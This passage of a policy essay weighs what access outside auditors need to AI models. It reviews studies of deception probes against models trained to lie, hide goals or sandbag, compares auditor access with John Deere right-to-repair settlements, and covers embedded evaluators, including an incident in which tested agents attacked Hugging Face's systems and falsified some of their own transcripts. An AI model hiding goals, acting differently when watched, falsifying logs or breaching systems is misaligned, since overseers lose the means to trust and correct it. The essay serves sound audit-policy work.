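These results apply to an auditor looking for the same kind of lie that it trained the networks on. Goyal's group also tested the networks on other kinds. In one, the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question when a user announced a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice test, and in a third, it misdescribed its own character.

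With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra layers sometimes helped. On the false denials, going from the reply text to full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.68 for Mistral. On the deliberate wrong choices, Llama's score was 0.57 with token probabilities and only 0.49, no better than guessing, with every layer. More training data from the original kind of lie tended to make the networks that used activations slightly worse at finding new kinds.

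The probable reason is overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that do not hold in general. Every lie in the training set followed an instruction to deceive. That instruction affects the model's activations, so the network may partly have learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie. With access to more layers, the network could pick up more of these incidental details, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

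For an auditor, having no examples of a lie that nobody has found yet is a more serious problem than having access to too few of the model's layers, because a regulator can order a vendor to hand over activations but can't order it to supply those examples.

### Probes compared with reading the transcript

A probe can score very well and still add nothing if anyone reading the conversation would reach the same verdict. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a study of tools that express activations in words, describes this problem in earlier work. Simple probes separated honest from deceptive replies by Llama 3.3 with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but the deception was visible in the transcripts or written reasoning. The probes also partly reacted to scenarios about deception, whether or not the model was deceiving anyone.

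In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed a stricter measure, which is how much a monitor that already reads the transcript improves when it also receives the probe's scores. Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as a weak advantage for white-box methods. Comparing the monitor with and without the probe is the right test for a lawmaker, because a duty to disclose activations is hard to justify if an auditor could score as well without them.

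*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reports a stronger result. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 varied transcripts and tried them on AI agents that did an ordinary job while secretly pursuing another. After each action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They then filled in "yes" and "no" in turn as the answer and compared the probe's readings.

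On one set of these tasks the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. This small difference matters more when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in the secret task than a monitor using the model Kimi K3.

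The comparison somewhat favours the probes because the monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning, which outside evaluators sometimes get. The leading closed models might also have made better monitors, but their providers' systems blocked too many requests.

Hollinsworth's group also tested cases that no one could solve by reading transcripts. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one model's denials were true. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the two sets of denials, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models with hidden goals. This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can learn something from a model's activations that can't be learned from its answers.

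However, a much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Its median score over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. An auditor could do this with token probabilities and control over the text, without any activations. The probes did clearly better in some other tests, particularly on smaller models.

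An auditor's findings can depend on when the model is tested as well as on access to its internals. The researchers trained one of the eight models to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, but to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies when the model denied this goal to business customers, but only 2 per cent when it gave the same denial to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not, in effect, believe it has the goal when serving free users. An auditor who tested only the free service would probably have cleared the model, even with access to every activation.

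### Matching access to the question

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that a regulator could adopt. Each level combines a degree of access to the model with an amount of information about it, and they treat the time allowed for the evaluation separately. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information, AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large increase in capability, and AL3 when capabilities change fundamentally or a decision to release the model depends on the result.

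The levels are simple to refer to, and they rightly treat documents as part of access. But they mostly rise with the model's capability or risk, while the experiments suggest that access should depend on the auditor's question. A fairness audit of a very powerful model may need thousands of queries and no activations. An audit of whether a developer has swapped the answers may need access to several layers, even if the model is old and unremarkable. Cen and Alur's approach implies that a duty should name the question first and then the items the auditor needs. Vendors would then have to provide less in some cases and more in others.

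Charnock's group has a stronger case about time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The blue team in the sandbagging game used 240 person-hours, which is a week and a half of full-time work for four people, and still misjudged most of the models. Deeper access takes longer to use because somebody has to train the probes, check them for false alarms and investigate the results. Full access for five days might therefore be less useful to an auditor than token probabilities for a month.

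### What remains untested on frontier models

Taylor's, Sheshadri's, Goyal's and Hollinsworth's groups all worked with open-weight models because anyone can read their activations. The largest model Goyal's group used had 72 billion weights and was already old when the study appeared. Hollinsworth's group used much larger and newer models and found that probes generally improved as the models grew, which is encouraging. But *Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving, cites earlier work in which simple deception probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model.

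The faults in most of these experiments were also artificial. Sheshadri's group warns that brief, narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. *Did you lie?* raises the reverse problem, that a model trained to deny a goal may not hold the belief it is supposedly lying about. Researchers could then record a probe as failing when it was right to find no lie. Hollinsworth's group suspected this of a model trained to do badly at mathematics. The probe's score on the model's denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

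The most useful experiment for a lawmaker would give several outside teams different levels of access to the same closed frontier model, one with a fault that arose in ordinary training. The developer would have to agree to this access and tell the researchers afterwards what its own staff had found.

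## Tractor repair: the reduced tool and the equal-access rule

For years Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors and combine harvesters, had two versions of its repair software. Authorised dealers used the full version, and farmers could subscribe to a weaker one. The gap led to private lawsuits, a federal monopoly case and, in July 2026, a settlement with a detailed equal-access rule. Outside evaluators of AI models are in a similar position to the farmers, because they can usually see far less of a model than the developer's own staff can.

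### How a fault stops a tractor

A large Deere tractor or combine can have more than 20 onboard computers, called electronic control units. The one that runs the engine also monitors the exhaust. Many modern diesel engines spray a mixture of urea and water into the exhaust, and a catalyst uses the mixture to turn nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, into nitrogen and water. A sensor measures how much nitrogen oxide is left.

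If the sensor fails during the harvest, the control unit can no longer detect whether the exhaust is clean, so it stores a trouble code and warns the driver. If nobody fixes the fault, the unit cuts the engine's power in stages until the machine can barely work. Engineers call this an inducement, because it pushes the owner to make the repair, and farmers call it limp mode.

Once a new sensor is installed, someone may still have to test the exhaust system, clear the fault code and lift the limit on the engine's power. All of these steps need software that can communicate with the control unit.

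Deere's dealers have used such software, called Service ADVISOR, since about 1999. The *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes what it can do. It was filed with five states by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, which also enforces competition law. Technicians use the software to run tests, read and clear codes, calibrate control units, and reprogram them with software from Deere's server. New control units, and some sensors and valves, won't work without this reprogramming. The tool also gives technicians access to a database of known solutions and a help desk, where Deere's engineers try to solve problems the database doesn't cover.

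### The version for farmers

In 2017 Deere launched Customer Service ADVISOR for farmers and independent shops. In 2025 the FTC gave its price as $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal. Users got less diagnostic information than dealers and could not reprogram control units, consult the database or contact the help desk. The FTC alleged that tools from other companies, such as Bosch, could not clear every fault code, and that Deere regarded those tools as comparable to its own customer version. It did not list clearing codes among the functions missing from Deere's customer version.

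A farmer with the customer version could therefore diagnose a fault, buy and fit the part, and then discover that only a dealer could make it work. Across 14 families of equipment, only 185 of the 2,958 codes that required a dealer, about 6 per cent, came with a message telling the owner to contact one. A Deere witness testified that the company kept no list of the codes a customer could resolve alone, and that making one would take 16 hours of engineers' time for each model. The FTC argued that some owners also went to the dealer for jobs they could have done themselves, because they could not tell in advance which jobs required one.

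Dealers generally charged between $130 and $200 an hour in 2024, but waiting for a repair could cost a farmer much more. Jared Wilson, who farms 3,100 acres in Missouri, told a court that he lost nearly $30,000 worth of soybeans while a machine stood idle for four days (Neeley, 2026, *Farmer Fights Deere's $99M Settlement*). He could not install the part himself because it needed reprogramming, but he was also waiting for it to arrive, so the full software alone might not have saved the crop.

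The FTC quoted a Deere employee who expected the price of the customer version to put off nearly everyone, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". In the employee's experience, offering such a tool greatly reduced complaints and did not hurt the dealers' service business. The FTC chose the quotation to help its case, and Deere has never admitted the allegations. But any vendor under pressure has the same incentive to offer a weaker tool, because doing so costs little and lets the vendor truthfully tell legislators that a tool is on sale. Legislators would learn more by asking which repairs an outsider can finish with the tool.

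Deere also had a commercial reason to keep repairs with its dealers, who almost always fit Deere parts, while farmers and independent shops often choose cheaper ones. Dealers can fairly object to independent shops getting the full software. They pay a monthly fee for it at each location, and their contracts require them to stock Deere parts and promote Deere's service. An independent shop would compete with them without these obligations. This is a good reason to charge the shop a realistic price, but not to refuse to sell it the software.

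### Promises instead of laws

In 2018 the trade associations of equipment makers and dealers pledged to give farmers manuals and diagnostic tools for new tractors and combines by 2021. Deere went further in January 2023 and signed a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation, and several other manufacturers signed similar ones later that year. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's survey *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), farmers and independent repairers would get diagnostic tools and repair materials, and in exchange the organisations that signed would not pursue or support legislation that went beyond the memoranda.

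By accepting, the Farm Bureau got written commitments for the whole country without having to fight for a bill in every state. But it gave up its strongest means of pressure and got little that it could enforce. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that the promised tools were often unavailable, unreasonably expensive or worse than the dealers' tools, and that the memoranda had few or no enforcement mechanisms. According to the FTC, Deere claimed that its memorandum required it to provide only the customer version of its repair tool, and cited both the tool and the memorandum when it opposed state repair bills.

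The carmakers who signed the 2014 memorandum already faced a repair law in Massachusetts. When Deere signed its memorandum with the Farm Bureau, no state had a repair law for farm equipment, so the Farm Bureau had no statute to copy or to rely on if the agreement failed.

A few months later, in 2023, Colorado passed a law requiring manufacturers to provide parts, tools, documents and software for farm equipment on fair and reasonable terms. The memorandum could not prevent this because it bound only its signatories. By July 2026, 13 states had some kind of repair law, but Faegre Drinker still listed Colorado as the only one that covered farm equipment. California, Minnesota and Washington exempt it from their electronics laws. The memoranda gave hesitant legislators an easy argument for waiting, though they may not be the main reason other states held back, since manufacturers and dealers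 also lobbied heavily.

### Two lawsuits and two settlements

Farmers began suing Deere in 2022, and the courts combined their cases into a class action in Illinois. The FTC and the states of Illinois and Minnesota sued in the same court in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined them the next month. They accused Deere of illegally monopolising repairs that needed the full software. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against suing because he thought it would disrupt settlement talks. In June 2025 the judge rejected Deere's attempt to end the case early, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). Deere also launched a better tool for customers in 2025, Operations Center PRO Service, which lets them reprogram control units.

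Deere announced in April 2026 that it would settle with the farmers for $99 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to provide digital repair tools for ten years. Denver Caldwell, the Deere vice president responsible for customer support, said the company was committed to giving customers and other repairers access to repair resources.

Supporters and critics of the payment measure it differently. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that farmers would recover 26 to 53 per cent of what they were overcharged, compared with 5 to 15 per cent in typical cases of this kind. This implies total overcharges of roughly $190 million to $380 million. Wilson, the Missouri farmer, objected that the payments come to 4.1 to 13.9 per cent of the full range of damages estimated by the farmers' own expert, an estimate that leaves out lost crops.

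Lawyers' fees could take $45 million and litigation expenses another $6 million, which would leave about $48 million for a class of more than 200,000. If everybody claimed, the average payment would be about $240. Actual payments will depend on how many hours of dealer labour farmers paid for. If claims covered 4 million hours, a farmer who had paid for 30 hours would receive $360, or $12 an hour. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a guide from a farm advocacy group, warns that farmers who do nothing will get no money but still give up their right to sue over the same conduct.

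Wilson had been a lead plaintiff until the farmers' lawyers dropped him, he says because he opposed the deal. The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in May 2026 and again in August, when he found "no obvious reasons to doubt its fairness", as Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports. By then both sides had agreed that the term repair resources meant the same thing in this settlement as in the FTC's.

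Wilson later compared the claims data with records from 13 farms, including his own. He alleged that invoices were missing or duplicated, and that some farmers were listed for repairs to machines they had already sold. Martin (2026), in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, reports that the court scheduled a hearing for 4 December on Wilson's emergency request to suspend the deadlines. After a further hearing on 19 January 2027, the judge is due to decide whether the whole settlement is fair, so the objection is still open.

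### The FTC settlement, clause by clause

The FTC and the five states announced their own settlement with Deere on 8 July 2026. It pays farmers nothing and does not affect their private claims. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) sets out the terms. The order has the force of law once the judge signs it, and Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

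| Subject | What Deere must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Supply independent repairers and anyone who owns or leases Deere farm equipment in the United States | Deere may require a repairer to have the owner's consent |
| Resources | Provide the equivalent of what dealers have at the time, including 27 listed capabilities | Deere keeps its intellectual property, and dealers keep their sales and record-keeping software to themselves |
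| Price | Offer fair and reasonable terms, judged by seven factors | The order sets no maximum price |
| Dealers | Instruct them to sell the tools to anyone who asks, and not to retaliate against people who do their own repairs | Dealers may still consider a customer's location, credit and compliance with the law |
| Reports | Report to the FTC and the states every 60 days until the rollout is complete, and also once a year | Deere has no duty to publish the reports |
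| Inspection | Open its records and let officials interview staff, on five days' notice | Legal privilege still applies |
| Duration | Comply for ten years | The court can extend the order after a violation |

The 27 capabilities include clearing codes, pairing new electronic parts with the machine, and restarting it after an emissions shutdown, all of which farmers had fought over. The duty also covers any other function the machine needs to work fully to factory specifications, so Deere can't withhold one just because it isn't listed.

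The price factors include what dealers pay, what the tool costs Deere to provide, what other manufacturers charge, and whether farmers and independent shops can afford it. The affordability factor directly addresses the complaint about the 2017 tool. But the order does not rank the factors, and they can conflict. For example, a price that suits a dealer's full-time workshop may be far too high for a farmer who needs the software twice a year.

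Most of the duties apply from the date of the order, and Deere has until 31 December 2026 to meet nearly all the rest, such as making it possible to reprogram a machine without an internet connection. One exception, with no fixed date, covers Deere machines with engines from another manufacturer, which the public version of the order calls Company A. Deere must make its best reasonable efforts to get Company A's approval, and must provide certain functions for those engines within 90 days of receiving it. If Company A refuses, owners will still have to go to a dealer for those functions. The same problem could arise with an AI product built on another company's model.

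Deere must also share future repair tools, including new versions of existing ones, once more than half of its US dealer locations have them. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), Ferguson explains that a tool this widespread is no longer an experiment and is likely to affect competition. Wilson called the same threshold in the farmers' settlement a loophole.

Both have a point. Suppose Deere has 1,400 dealer locations in the United States. It could supply a new tool to 700 of them, perhaps including all the busiest, and the duty would apply only when it supplied the 701st. The other 700 dealers would also lack the tool and would presumably complain, so staying below the threshold would hurt Deere commercially. The FTC might also argue that the general duty to match what dealers have "then" already covers a function that a repair requires. The order directs the court to interpret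 its terms in a way that restores competition, which would support that argument.

Deere must tell the FTC if it decides that a widely distributed repair tool falls outside the order. This duty applies when more than half of dealer locations get a new tool and Deere has no plan to offer outsiders an equivalent. Deere must notify the FTC within ten days and give its reasons. Its regular reports must also list complaints and explain how it set its prices, and simply asserting compliance is not enough.

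If Deere breaks the order, the FTC can ask the court to hold it in contempt, and needs to show only that a violation is more likely than not. It can also sue over a past violation for four years after the order expires. The earlier promises had no comparable enforcement terms. But according to the law firm Freshfields, the FTC's current leaders have described remedies that depend on a company's future conduct as difficult to monitor and enforce.

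### The emissions argument

Deere has long argued that full access would let farmers defeat emissions controls. The concern has a basis, since some owners of diesel vehicles and machines do pay to have those controls removed. Whether it justifies withholding the dealers' software depends on which function a farmer would use.

According to the FTC, the dealer's software handles reprogramming, which sounds like the riskiest function, only by installing files that Deere supplies. The technician can't alter the files or see their source code. An owner who wanted an engine to run permanently without its emissions controls would need software from another source. The farmers' settlement also limits changes to core software and factory performance settings, according to RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window*.

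Restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown is a harder case because it temporarily overrides a pollution control. The Clean Air Act prohibits disabling such controls but makes an exception for repairs that leave them working properly. In early 2026 guidance, the EPA took the position that owners and repairers may temporarily override the controls for a repair, as long as the machine then returns to its approved condition. Faegre Drinker suggests the guidance may create new legal protection for people who repair vehicles and equipment.

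This leaves Deere with the much narrower argument that a farmer could restart the machine, skip the repair and restart it again the following week. The FTC's order allows the override only in connection with a repair, and users must log in with their own credentials, so Deere could record each restart and look for machines restarted suspiciously often. Deere has always trusted dealers with the override, although they could misuse it in the same way.

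The FTC's evidence also suggests that Deere's people knew the argument was weak. They had acknowledged earlier EPA guidance that emissions repair tools available to dealers should be available to others. One dealer nevertheless called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". A cynical motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but the EPA also disagreed with it.

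### Compliance so far

There is little public evidence on compliance, partly because the last capabilities aren't due until the end of December 2026 and Deere's reports go to officials. The best available figure is Deere's own count of about a thousand daily users of PRO Service a year after its launch, which Tsai quotes from a WIRED article. The FTC counted at least 1.8 million pieces of Deere farm equipment in the United States in 2023. Most machines don't need diagnosing on a given day, so a thousand daily users doesn't prove that the tool is failing. The WIRED reporter had the impression that Deere was having trouble making customers aware of the tool. The order requires Deere to write to recent customers and post a notice on its home page, which should help if lack of awareness is the main obstacle.

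Test repairs would provide more useful evidence. The FTC could give an independent shop and a dealer machines with the same faults, then compare how many each one fixed and how often the shop had to call the dealer.

### Equal access without dealers

Farmers' access to repair tools can be compared with that of Deere's dealers, but AI developers have no equivalent to dealers. The order's definition of a repair tool excludes information that Deere has never distributed outside the company, so farmers have no claim to an engineer's private notes. If a legislature copied that wording into an AI law, developers would owe outsiders very little, because they have never released their most revealing tools. The law would have to compare outsiders' access with that of the developer's own staff. This would demand more of developers, since tools built for a few colleagues may be unfinished, undocumented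 and tied to the company's internal systems.

A threshold of half the staff wouldn't work either, because a team that studies activations may be a tiny part of the company and the only one that ever needs its tools. A better trigger would be reliance, so that outsiders could claim access to a tool once the developer had used its results to approve a release or support a public claim about safety. Genuine experiments would stay private, which was also Ferguson's aim with the dealer threshold.

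Under the order, factory specifications can be used to decide whether a function is necessary for a repair, but an audit has no equivalent standard. If the duty were defined by the question the auditor is trying to answer, as Cen and Alur's approach implies, the developer would have to provide whatever its own staff would use to answer that question.

A developer could also offer outside evaluators a reduced tool, such as probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The developer might have good reasons for these limits, but a regulator could still find out how much they hinder outside evaluators by giving the developer's staff and an outside team the same question about the same model and comparing their answers.

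The Farm Bureau's bargain may be the more immediate warning, because outside evaluators now depend largely on access that developers choose to give. Evaluators who need a developer's permission for their next project have a reason to keep quiet about legislation, even if no contract requires them to.

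## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: the terms of access

Until 2026, AI developers mostly let outsiders test a new model in the last days or weeks before its release. The developer chose the testers, set the time and usually offered only an API. In 2026 some companies began to let embedded evaluators work inside their offices and systems. Like the memoranda that tractor makers signed with farmers' organisations, these arrangements depend on the vendor's consent, so their terms show how much access a vendor will give when nobody can force it to.

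### Testing shortly before release

Some evaluators had more than 20 working days with a model, some had less than a week, and others got it only after release. OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities including hacking, deception and laboratory planning. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also cut it short. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

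*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early tests as informal pilots rather than audits. Anthropic, OpenAI and others supplied some non-public access and free computing credits, and confidentiality agreements covered the work. After testing GPT-4, the evaluators had warned that they could not judge the model reliably without its final version and permission to fine-tune it. METR therefore wanted formal commitments on access.

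Testing a finished model also comes too late for some faults. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst harm could come from models that a company uses internally long before it releases them. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently when tested.

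In early 2026, METR tried a broader approach and examined companies instead of individual releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. This was much deeper access than an API offers, and in exchange the companies controlled which non-public information METR could publish. METR wrote each company a private report, and after each company had approved what could be released, METR published a joint report.

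### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI allowed them to publish the general terms of their access, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in some detail.

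OpenAI first offered two days on its premises. The investigators found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, which made six days in all. It set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
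- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

The first six were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three other topics from METR's proposal were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned fixes. A mechanic working under the same terms could establish what a tractor did when it broke down, but not why the part failed or whether the repair would hold.

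The investigators received more complete records as the work went on. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that an evaluator who gets only what the developer considers relevant can't easily tell what is missing. On their third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, all with raw reasoning. To check for omissions, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from a separate record and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

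Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's limit on how fast they could run those agents became a condition of access, and OpenAI raised it from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, reading them all once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one.

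The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for this analysis. They could not query the main model in the incident, which OpenAI had never released. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request more data, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

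OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

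The investigators had reason to call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI opened a live investigation to outsiders, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided more data when they complained. The investigators stand by their findings, but they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A mechanic who writes a damning report on a tractor has no such worry, because inspecting the next one doesn't require the manufacturer's invitation.

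The investigation sets a much better precedent for records than for scope. Six days were probably too few to study how training had produced the behaviour, so leaving that question out was defensible in August. But a company that used the same terms after every incident would never have to let outsiders investigate that question.

### When the log is unreliable

The investigators found clear evidence that agents had partly falsified 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the automated search had missed some cases. All the falsifications they found were small, but they could not rule out more extensive ones, which might have been harder to detect.

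Equal access to the logs would not solve this problem, because the developer's staff would be reading the same falsified record. A duty to share logs would also have to require storing them where the system under investigation can't alter them. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Car regulators faced a milder version of this problem and required the diagnostic port to show whether someone had recently cleared the memory. An AI log could likewise show gaps and changes, and an evaluator could compare it with a copy stored on a separate system.

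The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators worked out their own method and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A logging standard that required a time stamp for every action would have made this work unnecessary.

### The September pledges

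The incident drew wide public attention to the risks of AI, and within weeks the heads of the leading companies were promising closer outside scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents this as a response to Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

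More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then tried to define what such promises should mean. They published their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Rumman Chowdhury, Miles Brundage, Stephen Casper, and staff of METR and Transluce, two organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors.

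The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company, with no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with it. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company should not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and such conclusions should not put their funding at risk.

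Under the last condition, evaluators should have access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and should be able to speak candidly with staff one to one. The letter makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Three days later, in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Casper and six co-authors recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They wanted evaluators to start with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned with its intentions. They also argued that working on site can be more secure than remote access, which partly answers vendors' fear that outsiders will copy the weights.

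On 22 September OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept a similar delay, because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. That reason is weaker when assessors find that a company's tests were poor, because nobody can exploit poor tests in the same way.

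### The argument over publication

By October the companies were bargaining for more control than the pledges implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Under two possible safeguards described by one of the sources, company employees would watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended redactions as protecting confidential information.

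Companies have reason to fear that evaluators will take what they learn to rivals. Someone who has spent four months reading a company's training records will remember the useful parts, so a limit on where evaluators work next addresses this risk more directly than a right to edit the report. The limit would do the least harm if it applied to individuals. Few organisations can do this work, and METR has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a limit on whole organisations would let one company block an evaluator from working with competitors that also need it. Having employees watch the evaluators is harder to defend, because staff are less likely to be candid in front of a colleague who may report back.

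Control over publication is harder to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a way of rewarding a model taught it to deceive, that method might be both the main finding and valuable to a competitor. Another of Reuters' sources, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

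On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which went further.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. The team would examine training, test results and OpenAI's internal use of the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. METR's first task is to look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful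 results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and query checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. The non-profit gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It also gets raw reasoning, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

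Goodfire's task comes closest to the dispute's nominal subject, because its researchers will analyse model internals directly. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is odd to have a company assess a client that has tried to buy it.

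The table compares the September pledges and the Forum's conditions with terms that Transluce and Apollo have disclosed.

| Point | Pledge or condition | Terms of the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Altman: "employee-like". Forum: the same as senior staff who do comparable work | Transluce gets selected models and tests. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Talking to staff | Forum: candid, one to one | Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
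| Who chooses | Forum: several independent organisations | OpenAI chose all four, and must approve each Transluce employee who takes part |
| Who pays | Forum: no payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who edits | Amodei: no editorial control by the company. Forum: redactions only for a limited time and on listed grounds | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

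The terms of access match the pledges most closely on money. Refusing payment removes an obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on the company to invite them back.

Surprisingly, the Forum's signatories did not ask in their letter for anyone other than the company to choose the evaluators. Under repair law, the owner picks the mechanic, and the manufacturer has to sell that mechanic the tools. OpenAI has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets, and the Transluce agreement lets it do so for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can avoid the most hostile ones without giving a reason.

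Besides covering the choice of interviewees, the rules on staff bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also means that an employee's warning may never appear in a report if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't get the documents to support it, although Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

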